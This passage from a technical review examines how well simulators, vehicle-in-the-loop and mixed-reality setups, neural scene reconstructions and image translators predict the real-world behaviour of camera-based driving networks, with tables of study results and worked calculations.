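The first two rows contradict each other. Each constant-throttle trial lasted three seconds, so a simulated car that went 30% further than the real one must also have been faster on average, but the table lists it as 70% slower. At 0.18 metres per second it would have covered about half a metre, not 3.74 metres. If the speed difference should have a plus sign, the simulated car averaged 1.04 metres per second and would have covered 3.1 metres, which is still too short. The real car's figures do not match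 either, since 0.61 metres per second for three seconds gives 1.8 metres. The study may have averaged speed and distance over different periods. The simulated car clearly responded differently to the throttle, but it is unclear from these numbers whether it was too fast or too slow.

Subtracting the differences gives the simulated car a turning radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, but the real car turned much more widely to the left than to the right. The researchers suspect that the simulator's steering was calibrated on right turns. Their track has mostly right-hand bends, so it would expose this fault less than a track with more left-hand bends.

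Such errors shrink when a controller can correct them. When the cars followed a series of target points using their measured positions, the simulated path stayed within 7 to 13 centimetres of the real one on straight, gently curving, near and far routes. On sharp turns, the difference was 38 centimetres.

The vehicle-in-the-loop setting moves a real car, so it uses the physical car's motors, tyres and steering. The published path difference under constant throttle is about 1 millimetre, which is implausibly small for two separate drives of a toy-sized car. It probably reflects how exactly the simulator copied the tracked position. The claimed improvement of more than 90% therefore confirms that the tracking works, not that the motion model is better. In the braking test, vehicle-in-the-loop was 5 centimetres from the physical result, while pure simulation was only 2 centimetres from it.

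### Whether perception mattered more than actuation

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception gap contributed more than the actuation gap to differences in driving. Their clearest case is the camera network in N2, which still failed 5 of 5 times with real motion and simulated images but never failed once the images were also real. The ablation supports the same conclusion for the depth controller.

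The conclusion is probably right for this car on these tracks, but it is less certain that the difference between the two gaps would be as large elsewhere. The camera network had already failed every simulated N2 run, so adding real motion could not have produced more failures. The study did not include vehicle-in-the-loop tests in the new room. It also had no setting that combined real images with simulated motion, which would have shown how much poor actuation harms a camera network that interprets its images correctly.

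Simulated images were also a severe test for this network because it had not been trained on them. Its failures in N2 may be due as much to the unfamiliar images as to inaccuracies in the simulator, and a network trained on a mixture of real and simulated images might have passed. The unfamiliar images seem to have mattered when an obstacle on a bend left little room for error. They were not enough on their own to make the network fail, since it completed N1 and the new room in simulation.

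The test conditions made actuation easy. The car was small and slow and drove on a flat indoor floor, and the depth controller received almost perfect measurements of the car's position. Both controllers ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, and a dedicated network carried the images and commands. This avoided any delay that a slower onboard computer would have added. A heavier or faster vehicle with an onboard computer could have a larger actuation gap.

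The structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.21 for simulated images of obstacles to 0.93 for mixed-reality ones. A high score is almost guaranteed for mixed-reality images because their floor, lanes and background are real. The result in the new room was almost guaranteed too, because whatever made the network leave its lane there, whether clutter, lighting or thin lines, was also in the mixed-reality images. N2 is a better test of the method because the network had to steer around virtual obstacles, and its path was within 0.30 metres of its path in the physical test.

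The researchers acknowledge that their simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic may have exaggerated the differences. They recommend simulation for early testing and broad coverage, vehicle-in-the-loop for refining control, and mixed reality for checking perception. They also suggest replaying simulated failures in the last two settings before full physical testing. Based on their results, a vehicle-in-the-loop replay of the camera network's five N2 failures would have wrongly confirmed them all, so a failure that might come from the images needs a mixed-reality replay. Neither kind of replay would have revealed the failures missed in the new room and, with the depth controller, in N2.

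### Mixed reality on a full-size vehicle

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any of this holds for full-size cars. Other researchers have built larger and newer test systems. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues counts 28 studies that use vehicle-in-the-loop tests on the road and 21 that use mixed reality, but researchers use these labels loosely, as they do "hardware-in-the-loop".

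*A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes small robots that perceive their surroundings through virtual cameras and LiDAR in the CARLA driving simulator. Motion capture keeps each robot's virtual copy in the right place. Because the images are simulated, this setup is closer to vehicle-in-the-loop than to mixed reality under the definitions used for the Donkey Car. *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) calls its system vehicle-in-the-loop, but the system inserts virtual objects into real camera images, which is closer to mixed reality under the same definitions.

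Shen and colleagues used a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. High-precision satellite positioning and motion sensors replaced the motion-capture cameras. The software estimated the sunlight from the weather, location and time of day, and drew shadows for the virtual objects. It used a stereo camera's depth measurements to hide virtual objects behind closer real ones. This setup let the researchers send virtual pedestrians into the path of a moving vehicle without endangering anyone.

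The researchers compared two camera-based controllers in 40 variations of dangerous scenarios. One had separate stages for detection, tracking and planning, and the other was a network that had learned to brake from human driving. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, the staged controller collided in 96% of runs and the learned one in 58%. A person driving by watching the same blended video collided in 8%. The learned controller often braked too late, which it had seldom done in tests on recordings.

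To check the virtual objects, Shen and colleagues repeated some runs with a real obstacle instead of its virtual copy. The vehicle started from the same position and followed the same planned path. The controller with separate stages stopped without a collision with both the real and virtual obstacles, but the stopping points were 1.09 metres apart on average. Inserting the virtual objects added about a tenth of a second of processing. At this controller's target speed of 2 metres per second, that delay accounts for only about 0.2 metres of the difference.

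An error of a metre is harmless if the vehicle stops several metres short of an obstacle, but it could determine whether the vehicle hits a pedestrian who appears at the last moment. The paired runs covered only stationary obstacles, and the vehicle passed the test with both real and virtual ones, so these runs cannot show whether the collisions with virtual pedestrians would also have happened with real ones.

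## Rendering, lighting and the camera sensor

Lambertenghi and colleagues concluded that simulated images caused more of the Donkey Car's errors than simulated motion did. But a rendered image can differ from a photograph in many ways, and their tests do not show which differences caused the errors. Other researchers changed one part of a simulated camera at a time and found that, in good light, the shape of the lens, the colours and the exposure affected a network more than fine-grained noise did.

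### From the light source to the network

Ray tracing follows the paths light takes to a surface, both directly and after bouncing off other surfaces. Rasterisation, the faster method that game engines have traditionally used, draws each surface and approximates the bounced light and reflections. If the renderer leaves out a ceiling lamp's reflection on a shiny floor, the simulation can miss a real failure, because a steering network could mistake that bright streak for a lane line. If the renderer makes a shadow too dark, it can cause a failure that would not happen on the real vehicle, which is one possible explanation for TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's shadow.

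Game engines usually assume a pinhole camera, which keeps straight lines straight and places a point at angle θ from the centre of view f tan θ from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. Fitting a 160° view into 320 pixels requires a focal length of about 28 pixels, which leaves only half a pixel per degree at the centre. A wide-angle lens that spreads the angles evenly gives two pixels per degree everywhere. An obstacle straight ahead would look four times as wide through that lens as in the pinhole image, and a network that judges distance by size would brake or turn at the wrong moment.

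A real lens also blurs the image slightly, separates colours at sharp edges and darkens the corners. Even careful models can underestimate the darkening. In *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) compared a simulated Google Pixel 4a camera with a real one. The lens model predicted that brightness would fall by about 60% between the centre of the sensor and a point 3 millimetres away, but the measured fall was about 70%. They suspect the difference comes from the tiny lenses on the sensor's surface, which the model left out.

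The camera next has to choose an exposure, which determines how much light it collects. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, describe the pixel value I with an S-shaped curve,

I = 255 / (1 + e^(−AS)),

where S is the exposure and A sets the contrast. If A is 1 and S rises by 1, a floor with a pixel value of 240 becomes 249, and a lane line with a value of 250 becomes 253. The difference between them shrinks from 10 levels to about 4, so the line becomes harder to find. A real camera can overexpose the image in this way for several frames when a car drives out of a dark garage, whereas a renderer with a fixed brightness setting never does.

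The car also moves during the exposure, which blurs the image. If the car turns at 30° per second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, the view sweeps across 0.6°. With a 160° field of view spread over 320 pixels, that is a blur of about 1.2 pixels, which hardly matters. But a car moving at 1.4 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 1 metre turns at 80° per second, and the blur grows to 3.2 pixels, enough to wash out a thin lane line in the distance. A renderer normally draws a single instant, so its images lack this blur.

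Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image one row at a time. If reading the whole image takes 20 milliseconds, the bottom row in the 30° per second turn is shifted 1.2 pixels relative to the top row, which makes an upright post lean by about 0.3° in an image 240 rows high. The post leans the same way throughout a turn, so a network that estimates heading from the slope of lines could make a small but steady error.

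Noise comes from the light itself as well as the electronics. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one image to the next, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

N / √N = √N.

Without read noise, the signal-to-noise ratio for N photons is √N, so a quarter of the light halves it, from 10 with 100 photons to 5 with 25. The electronics add read noise, r, which does not depend on the light, and the ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). If r is 5, the two ratios drop to 8.9 and 3.5, so read noise makes the loss in dim light worse. Renderers often leave out noise or add the same amount everywhere, which makes dark areas cleaner than they would be in a photograph.

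Each pixel on a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two values from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, softens edges. The software then corrects for the colour of the light (white balance) and brightens the darker tones (gamma correction). Renderers produce all three colours for every pixel, usually with a perfect white balance, so a network may receive yellowish images from a real camera and neutral ones from the simulator.

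Finally, the software may compress the image and shrink it to the network's input size. Compression can smear fine texture and leave blocky edges, while a renderer usually outputs an uncompressed image. Shrinking can hide the earlier differences, because averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter. It can also create new differences. If the real system keeps only every eighth pixel, a line three pixels wide may disappear from some rows, while a simulator that renders directly at the smaller size would still show it.

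### Changing one part of the camera

In *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022), Elmquist, Serban and Negrut tested many of these steps with a one-sixth-scale car that detects cones in an indoor lab. They built a simulated copy of the lab with 20 lights, a reflective floor and a lens model accurate to within 1%. They then changed one feature at a time and gave the images to a detector trained only on real photographs. If the simulation were perfect, the detector would do equally well on real and simulated images with similar content. They developed this comparison in an earlier paper, *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022).

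Replacing the lens model with a pinhole camera made the simulation much less realistic by this measure. Most other changes had little effect, including adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 levels out of 256. Two simplifications, a single lamp instead of 20 and a cruder lens model, brought the detector's results slightly closer to those on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the cruder lens model made the cones narrower, which may have hidden errors in their shape.

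White balance mattered more when Elmquist and colleagues trained detectors on the simulated images. The real camera had not corrected for the colour of the lab's lights, and the original simulation copied that colour cast. When a detector was trained on correctly balanced images instead, its performance on simulated images was a poor predictor of its performance on real photographs. For nearly all the other versions, performance on simulated and real images differed by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered too large to inspire confidence.

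They repeated the tests with street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset from German and other cities. Matching the game's white balance to the photographs made the game images better for testing a network trained on real images, but worse as training images. Whether a camera model is good therefore depends on whether it is used for training or testing. No single change helped as much in either setting as a learned translation of the whole image.

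Liu, Lian and colleagues at Stanford University had earlier varied the sensor itself. In *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), they trained networks to detect cars in 3,000 ray-traced street scenes, then tested them on scenes taken with a different simulated sensor. They scored the networks by average precision, which combines missed cars and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Repeating the training changed the score by less than 0.01.

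| Trained on | Tested on | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10-bit colour sensor data | The same | 0.79 |
| 10-bit colour sensor data | 16-bit | 0.72 |
| 10-bit colour sensor data | 8-bit | 0.21 |
| Black-and-white sensor data | Colour | 0.79 |
| Exposure set for the road ahead | The same | 0.79 |
| Exposure set for the road ahead | Exposure set for the brightest area | 0.71 |

Switching from black-and-white to colour images made no difference, but reducing the number of brightness levels from 1,024 to 256 (8-bit) ruined the network's performance. The 8-bit images came straight from the sensor, and a car in shadow occupied only a few of their levels. Demosaicing the 8-bit images before training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.80. Networks trained at one gamma-correction setting often did poorly at another.

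Neither Liu and colleagues nor Elmquist and colleagues tested rolling shutter or compression. Both groups also studied object detection in individual images. A steering network might tolerate a missed car in the distance but react badly to a lane line that has moved by three pixels.

### How accurate a camera model can be

Lyu and colleagues, from the same Stanford group, checked the kind of simulation that Liu's team had used. They used a phone to photograph a Cornell box, a small open box with coloured walls that graphics researchers use as a test scene. They then measured the spectrum of its lamp and the colours of its walls, and simulated the box and the phone. The published colour sensitivity of the sensor did not match their measurements, so they fitted a correction, which brought the simulated colours to within about 9% of the measured ones. They also replaced the predicted darkening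 towards the edges of the image with the measured darkening.

The final match was close for blur, noise and reflected light. However, simulating one box took laboratory measurements and several corrections, and nobody could measure every wall and road surface in a city this way. The comparison also used nearly unprocessed sensor data because the phone's image processing is secret, so it left out white balance and gamma correction, two of the steps that mattered most to the networks.

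### Day, night and fog in a test hall

*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Reway, Drechsler and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that marks the parts of a camera image where a car can safely drive. The researchers set up a street with a cyclist dummy and an oncoming car at a proving ground in Ingolstadt, Germany, where they could control the light and fill an indoor hall with fog. They recorded the scene with a car's camera and rebuilt it in the CarMaker simulator. They then compared the share of truly free pixels that the network found in the real and simulated images.

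| Condition in the hall | Difference between simulated and real result |
|---|---|
| Daytime, 470 lux | 5.9% |
| Night, 13 lux | 8.6% |
| Fog, 20 m visibility | 335% |

The error reported for fog doesn't fit the study's description of it. The researchers say they divided by the real result, and they explain the error by the network finding no free space in some simulated frames. But a simulated result lower than the real one would give an error of at most 100%, and the reported error is larger. Either the simulated result was higher or they divided by the simulated one, and in both cases the two results differed by a factor of more than four. CarMaker's fog model lacked the physical quantities that describe real fog, and the researchers used the simulator's ready-made night and fog scenes.

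The small differences by day and night can hide detection errors, because a cyclist takes up few pixels and missing one barely changes a score averaged over the whole image. In the simulated daytime scene, the network missed the cyclist and detected a nonexistent car on the kerb. At night it missed the simulated cyclist again, although it had marked the real dummy as an obstacle.

The hall at night had one thirty-sixth of its daytime light. At the same exposure, photon noise alone would cut the signal-to-noise ratio to a sixth of its daytime value, so the finding that noise hardly matters in a well-lit lab may not hold in the hall at night. *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to a production object detector and added a second simulator and a fourth condition, rain.

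### Simulators built from recordings

Engineers can reconstruct a street from camera recordings instead of modelling every surface and lamp. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that gives the colour and density of any point in a scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Both methods adjust the model until its images match photographs taken from known positions.

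To render a new view, the software looks along a line from the camera through each pixel and blends what it meets, from front to back:

colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is the colour of each sample or blob and α is its opacity. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and leaves 40% for everything behind it.

These images include much of the real camera's colour and softness without a separate model of the sensor. They also include the lighting from when the car recorded them, which an ordinary reconstruction cannot change. A search like the one that found TaxiNet's afternoon failures would therefore need recordings from many times of day or a method for changing the light. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) lists changing weather and light as difficulties for standard NeRFs, along with objects that appear in only some of the photographs.

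Moving objects need separate models. NeuRAD, a NeRF system for driving scenes, treats each object as rigid, which suits cars better than walking pedestrians. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) used NeuRAD to test whether networks respond the same way to rendered and real frames. The test excluded night and heavy-rain scenes because no method at the time could reproduce lens flare and spray.

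The team rendered views along the recorded route, where real photographs were available for comparison. The networks had trained only on real images. The first three networks detect objects, and the fourth maps lane markings and road edges. The score is average precision, and agreement measures how closely a network's detections on rendered frames match its detections on the real ones. Both are out of 100.

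| Network | Score on real frames | Score on rendered frames | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 71.8 |

PETR and BEVFormer did equally well on real frames, but BEVFormer did far better in the simulator. The gap between simulated and real performance depends on the network as well as the renderer, so a simulator that works for one controller may mislead engineers about another.

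Training the networks further on NeRF-like images reduced the gap, from 58% to 24% for FCOS3D. However, the simulated results then apply to the retrained network rather than the original, so the engineer would have to put the retrained version on the vehicle. For PETR, retraining lowered the score on real frames from 38.6 to 31.4.

### Leaving the recorded path

A controller that fails usually leaves the path the recording car took, so the renderer has to show views that no camera recorded. Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated camera sideways and tested networks they had already retrained to tolerate NeRF images. BEVFormer's agreement with its detections on the original real frames, adjusted for the shift, fell from 77 with no shift to 68 at 1 metre and 60 at 2 metres. MapTRv2's score on its usual test scenes fell from 59 to 52 to 40 over the same shifts. In one example with a 2-metre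 shift, the network placed the car inside the road when it should have been straddling the edge.

Poor rendering is one possible cause of the lower scores. Another is that the networks had rarely been trained on views from outside a lane. When the team rotated the camera by 30°, MapTRv2 scored 19. After training on rotated NeRF images, it scored 43 on the same views, so much of the loss came from the unfamiliar angle. It is unknown how much of the remaining loss would also occur with a real camera, because there are no real photographs from the shifted positions.

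Newer methods try to repair the shifted views with generative networks. *SymDrive* (2025) compares several at a sideways shift of 3 metres, scoring how well detected vehicles overlap with their expected positions. Its own method scores 0.582, against 0.578 for its closest rival and 0.498 for an earlier splatting method. These are the developers' own figures, and the lead over the closest rival is too small to mean much. The score also does not measure whether a controller would steer the same way on a real road.

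### Driving a real street and its reconstruction

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's steering on a real street with its steering in simulation. A DAVE-2 network steered a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA, where the same network drove first with CARLA's own images and then with images from Gaussian splatting.

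| Images | Runs completed | Share of path outside the permitted corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 3 of 3 | 0% |
| Gaussian splatting | 3 of 3 | 67.3% |
| CARLA | 0 of 3 | Not reported |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and hit a parked car once, all within the first quarter of the route. Splatting removed these spurious failures. But with splatting, the simulated car spent two-thirds of its path outside a corridor that the real car never left, averaging about half a metre outside it on those stretches. If the safety requirement had been to stay in the corridor, this simulation would have predicted failure, although all three real runs would have passed.

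The real car never failed, so the experiment cannot show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. Three successful runs are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 71%. The reconstruction included only static scenery, and Jannussi and colleagues leave moving objects to future work.

Most of this evidence comes from developers testing their own tools. Jannussi and colleagues built *Cam2Sim*, and several of Lindström's team helped to develop NeuRAD, although their results were unfavorable to it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests its own rendering with a planner trained only on real images. From one set of rendered views to the other, the planner's perception score changed little, but its planning score fell more. The developers attribute the drop to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations and consider the rendering good enough.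 An independent test would let outside engineers choose the controller and the street, and would include drives in which the real car fails.

### Why realistic images can mislead

Developers often judge images by standard similarity scores such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the visual features of two sets of images. A lower FID means a closer match. In Munich, splatting cut the FID from 246 to 38, but the car still drove outside the corridor for most of the route.

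Lindström and colleagues found that detections on real and rendered frames tended to agree more closely when the renderings had a lower FID. This similarity score can help an engineer reject a bad reconstruction, but the engineer cannot use it to determine whether the remaining differences affect steering.

Carlson and colleagues trained a car detector on 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI, a simulated copy of streets in the German KITTI dataset, and it scored 54.6 out of 100 on real KITTI photographs. A detector trained on Grand Theft Auto images scored only 46.8, even though the images were more photorealistic, probably because the game's streets were less like KITTI's. Adding versions of the training images with random blur, noise, exposure and colour changes raised the scores to 61.9 and 51.2. Those changes made the detectors more tolerant of camera effects without reproducing any particular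 camera.

The Stanford results also show that networks trained on different ray-traced datasets can perform very differently on real photographs. On KITTI photographs, a network trained on Stanford's ray-traced images scored 0.62, while one trained on Synscapes, also ray-traced, scored 0.39. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Evaluation of Synthetic Images for Camera Object Detection Model*, likewise conclude that image quality alone is a limited guide and that developers should ask whether the simulation is reliable enough for the intended test.

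### Comparing outputs on paired images

A more direct test gives the same network a real image and a rendered one from the same position and compares its outputs. The engineer first drives the vehicle while an accurate positioning system records where the camera is and which way it points. The simulator then renders each view with the same lens and image size. The network's weights and the software that prepares its input stay fixed. For pair i, the difference is

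dᵢ = f(rendered imageᵢ) − f(real imageᵢ).

The average of d shows whether the rendered images consistently shift the output to one side, which matters more in a closed loop than errors that cancel out. If TaxiNet's position estimate were always 0.4 metres higher on real images than on rendered ones, and its heading estimates were the same, the real aircraft would settle 0.4 metres from where the simulated one does. A run that passes in simulation with a ρ of +0.3 could then fail on the runway.

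The engineer also needs pairs of real images taken from the same position a few minutes apart. If the controller's outputs for the two images in a pair differ by 1° on average, a 1° difference between a real image and a rendering doesn't show that the renderer is bad. Neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate evidence. At 21 images per second and 1.4 metres per second, 1,000 images from the Donkey Car's 11-metre track cover only about six laps of the same four bends.

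Some pairs of real and rendered images should come from positions near the edge of the lane, where failures begin. Stocco and colleagues already had photographs from such positions because they had placed their car there by hand. Rendering the same views and giving both sets to one steering network would have tested the simulator at positions that a recording of good driving doesn't cover.

For object detection, *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) pairs individual objects instead of whole images. It compares how well a network detected each rock in real and synthetic pictures of lunar terrain, and uses the result to choose the most realistic way of generating images. A comparison like this would have revealed the missing cyclist in Ingolstadt.

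A network can give the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart while relying on different parts of each. It might steer correctly by the lane lines in a photograph and by the edge of a building in the rendering, and the outputs would stop matching once the building was out of view. To detect this, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, search for a small change to each image that shifts the output by a set amount, then compare where those changes fall in the real and synthetic images.

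The researchers tested three networks on 96 image pairs, using ten versions of a generative network instead of a conventional renderer to make the synthetic images. On 60 more pairs from other scenes, they compared how closely a network's outputs for the two images agreed with how much the parts of the images that determined those outputs differed. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (between −0.07 and −0.02). Measurement error may partly explain this, because two methods of finding the decisive parts ranked the generators differently for steering and lane lines. In a control test, however, the method detected a difference that the researchers had planted.

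Of the ten generators, the one whose images were closest to their intended appearance achieved an overlap of only 0.38 between the drivable areas that the network marked in real and synthetic images. A generator that the researchers classed as a visual failure had the highest overlap, 0.58.

Paired images can also provide an inexpensive first check of a simulated counterexample. Engineers could park the vehicle at several positions from the last seconds before the simulated failure, photograph the view in matching light and compare the network's outputs on the photographs with its outputs in the simulator. If the network makes the same error on the photographs, a full physical replay is worthwhile. If it steers correctly on all of them, the rendered images probably caused the failure, although photographs from a parked car lack the motion blur and rolling-shutter distortion that occur while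 driving.

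## Translating images between simulator and camera

Accurate models of a lens, a sensor and every lamp take a lot of laboratory work, so some engineers instead train a network to redraw the whole image, which is called image translation. It can make a simulated road look like a photograph, or a photograph look like the simulator. Elmquist and colleagues found that image translation helped more than any single change to their camera model. But the network can move, remove or add features that a controller uses to steer.

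Engineers use translation for three purposes:

- to make simulated test images look real, usually for a network trained on photographs
- to make real images look simulated, so that a network trained in a simulator can steer a real vehicle
- to take measurements from real images, as Stocco and colleagues did when they trained their position estimator on translated images

In a simulated test, an image translator's mistake can cause a false failure or hide a real one. If the translator runs on the vehicle, it is part of the controller, so a mistake that sends the car off the road is a real failure. If it is used only for measurement, a mistake doesn't change how the car drives, but the tester may record the wrong result.

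### Two generators and two discriminators

A translator is simplest to train on pairs of simulated and real images taken from exactly the same position, but such pairs are hard to collect. CycleGAN, the network that Stocco and colleagues used, needs only unpaired collections of simulated and real images. *VR-Goggles for Robots* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2018) presents CycleGAN's formulas as the starting point for its own translator.

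CycleGAN consists of four networks. One generator, G_sim, turns a real image r into a simulated-looking one, and the other, G_real, turns a simulated image s into a realistic one. A discriminator, D_sim, estimates the probability that an image came from the simulator and not from G_sim. Another, D_real, does the same for photographs. The adversarial loss for the simulated side is

L_adv,sim = average of log D_sim(s) + average of log(1 − D_sim(G_sim(r))).

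Training adjusts D_sim to raise this loss and G_sim to lower it. If the translated images become indistinguishable from simulated ones, the best D_sim can do is output 0.5 for every image, which gives a loss of 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. The real side has a matching loss.

With the adversarial losses alone, G_sim could turn every photograph into the same convincing picture of a bend. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it to the other style and back:

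L_cyc = average of ‖G_real(G_sim(r)) − r‖₁ + average of ‖G_sim(G_real(s)) − s‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. Training the generators minimises L_adv,sim + L_adv,real + λL_cyc, where λ is the weight on the round-trip loss L_cyc.

### Why the lane can move

The cycle loss compares the original image with the one produced by translating it to the other domain and back. The steering network receives the intermediate image, which isn't part of this comparison. Suppose G_sim moves the lane four pixels left and G_real moves it four pixels right. The round trip restores the original image except for a thin strip at the edge, so the cycle loss is almost zero.

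The discriminators may not prevent this either. D_sim checks whether an image resembles the simulator's images, not whether it matches a particular photograph. If the simulated car sometimes drove slightly right of centre, an image with the lane shifted four pixels to the left would still resemble the simulator's. If left and right bends were equally common and otherwise alike, a translator could even mirror every image without increasing either kind of loss.

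The adversarial loss can cause the lane to shift during translation, because the loss is lower when the translated images have the same mix of lane positions as the target collection. If the real car stayed near the centre of the lane while the simulated car wandered, G_real can lower its loss by moving the lane towards the centre of the image.

In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) also found that translating a simulated view from a car that had nearly left the road made it look more like the ordinary driving in their real images. They believe this helped the network they were training learn to steer back from the edge. In a test, however, the same effect could hide a failure, because the network would receive images that seemed to come from a well-centred car while the simulated car drove off the road.

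### A four-pixel shift worked by hand

If the lens spreads the Donkey Car's 160° view evenly over 320 pixels, a shift of four pixels is an error of 2°. Suppose the controller steers to keep the centreline, at a point 1 metre ahead, in the middle of the image. If the translator moves the line four pixels to the left, the controller compensates until the true line is 2° to the right. On a straight road, the car settles parallel to the line at a distance of

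e = 1 m × tan 2° ≈ 0.035 m.

The car therefore drives about 3.5 centimetres too far left. The track allows an error of 26 centimetres, so this shift does not matter if the car is otherwise well centred. But if the car's largest error was already 24 centimetres to the left, the shift would increase it to 27.5 and change ρ from +2 to −1.5 centimetres. A shift the other way could turn a genuine failure into a pass.

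The effect can be larger on a full-size car. A pinhole camera with a 60° field of view and the same image width of 320 pixels has a focal length of about 277 pixels. If the controller steers by a point 20 metres ahead, a four-pixel shift moves the car 4 × 20 / 277 ≈ 0.29 metres sideways. Four pixels is 1.25% of the image's width, so a person comparing the two images could easily miss the shift.

### Guiding a diffusion model

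A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image appears. A text prompt, such as "a road in autumn", guides the result. Engineers can use a ready-made model instead of collecting images of autumn roads. However, different starting noise produces a different image, and the trees beside the road may change from one frame to the next.

To keep the road in place, engineers can give the model an extra input taken from the original image. Each type of input leaves something unspecified:

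- An edge map shows outlines but not what they belong to, so the edge of a lane line could become the edge of a shadow.
- A depth map shows the distance to each surface, but a painted line has no height and does not appear in it.
- A segmentation map shows which pixels are road, but it includes the lane lines only if they have a category of their own.

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), Baresi, Hu and colleagues compared three methods of altering images in the Udacity driving simulator. Instruction editing follows a command such as "change season to autumn" and can alter any part of the image. Inpainting keeps the simulator's road pixels and redraws everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that reworks the whole image, using an edge map to keep the outlines in place.

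Inpainting is the least likely of the three to alter the lane's position, because it leaves the road unchanged. But the test then leaves out changes in the road's appearance, such as the effect of darkness on the lane lines, because the road keeps its daytime brightness even in a night scene.

### Which image scores predict steering errors

An early tool, DeepRoad (2018), turned sunny road images into foggy or snowy ones. Baresi and colleagues point out that it tested networks on individual images and not in a closed loop.

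Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) also worked with separate images in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, but asked whether standard measures of image quality predict a network's errors. They translated simulated images with CycleGAN and with pix2pix, an older method that learns from paired examples, and saved each translator at three stages of training. They then ran a DAVE-2 steering network and a vehicle detector on the translated images. The steering test used 197 hand-matched pairs of simulated and real Donkey Car images, and the detection test used 1,064 pairs from Virtual KITTI and KITTI.

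On images from three of the six steering translators, DAVE-2's errors did not differ significantly from its errors on real images. The three included the half-trained pix2pix but not the most trained version. For vehicle detection, only the most trained CycleGAN met this standard. So a translator that works for one task may fail at another, and more training does not always help.

The researchers then tested 13 existing quality measures and two of their own. One of their own was the most consistent. It compares only the areas that matter most for each task, which are the road for steering and the vehicles for detection. The table shows how closely three of the measures correlated with the networks' errors across images. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means images with better scores tended to produce larger errors.

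| Difference measured | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or vehicle area | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Individual pixel values | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 |
| Features from a general image classifier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 |

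Squaring the correlation between the road-area score and steering error shows that the score accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in that error. For CycleGAN, simply comparing pixel values did just as well. An engineer could use the road-area score to reject bad translations, but a good score doesn't show that the network will steer correctly.

### Translated recordings of real drives

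In the 2023 follow-up, Stocco and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haq and colleagues, who had compared a network's errors on real drives with its errors on similar simulated ones. Haq and colleagues had counted two drives as similar if the network predicted similar steering for both, which made agreement more likely. Stocco and colleagues instead paired each of their 31 real recordings with its translation. The table compares their results with those for 31 of the earlier pairs, which came from other roads and another simulator. All the networks had been trained on real images.

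| Network | How the drives were paired | Average error changed by less than 2.5° | No significant difference in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Similar steering predictions | 74% | 3% |
| Autumn | Translation | 39% | 55% |
| Chauffeur | Similar steering predictions | 84% | 23% |
| Chauffeur | Translation | 90% | 77% |

Translation improved both results for Chauffeur, but Autumn did worse when judged by the 2.5° limit. The study also reports average changes of only 0.25° to 1.5°, but increases and decreases probably cancelled out in these averages. For a version of Autumn trained on simulated images, the average change was 0.25°, although the error changed by at least 2.5° in 32% of the drives. If the average had ignored whether each change was an increase or a decrease, those drives alone would have brought it to at least 0.8°.

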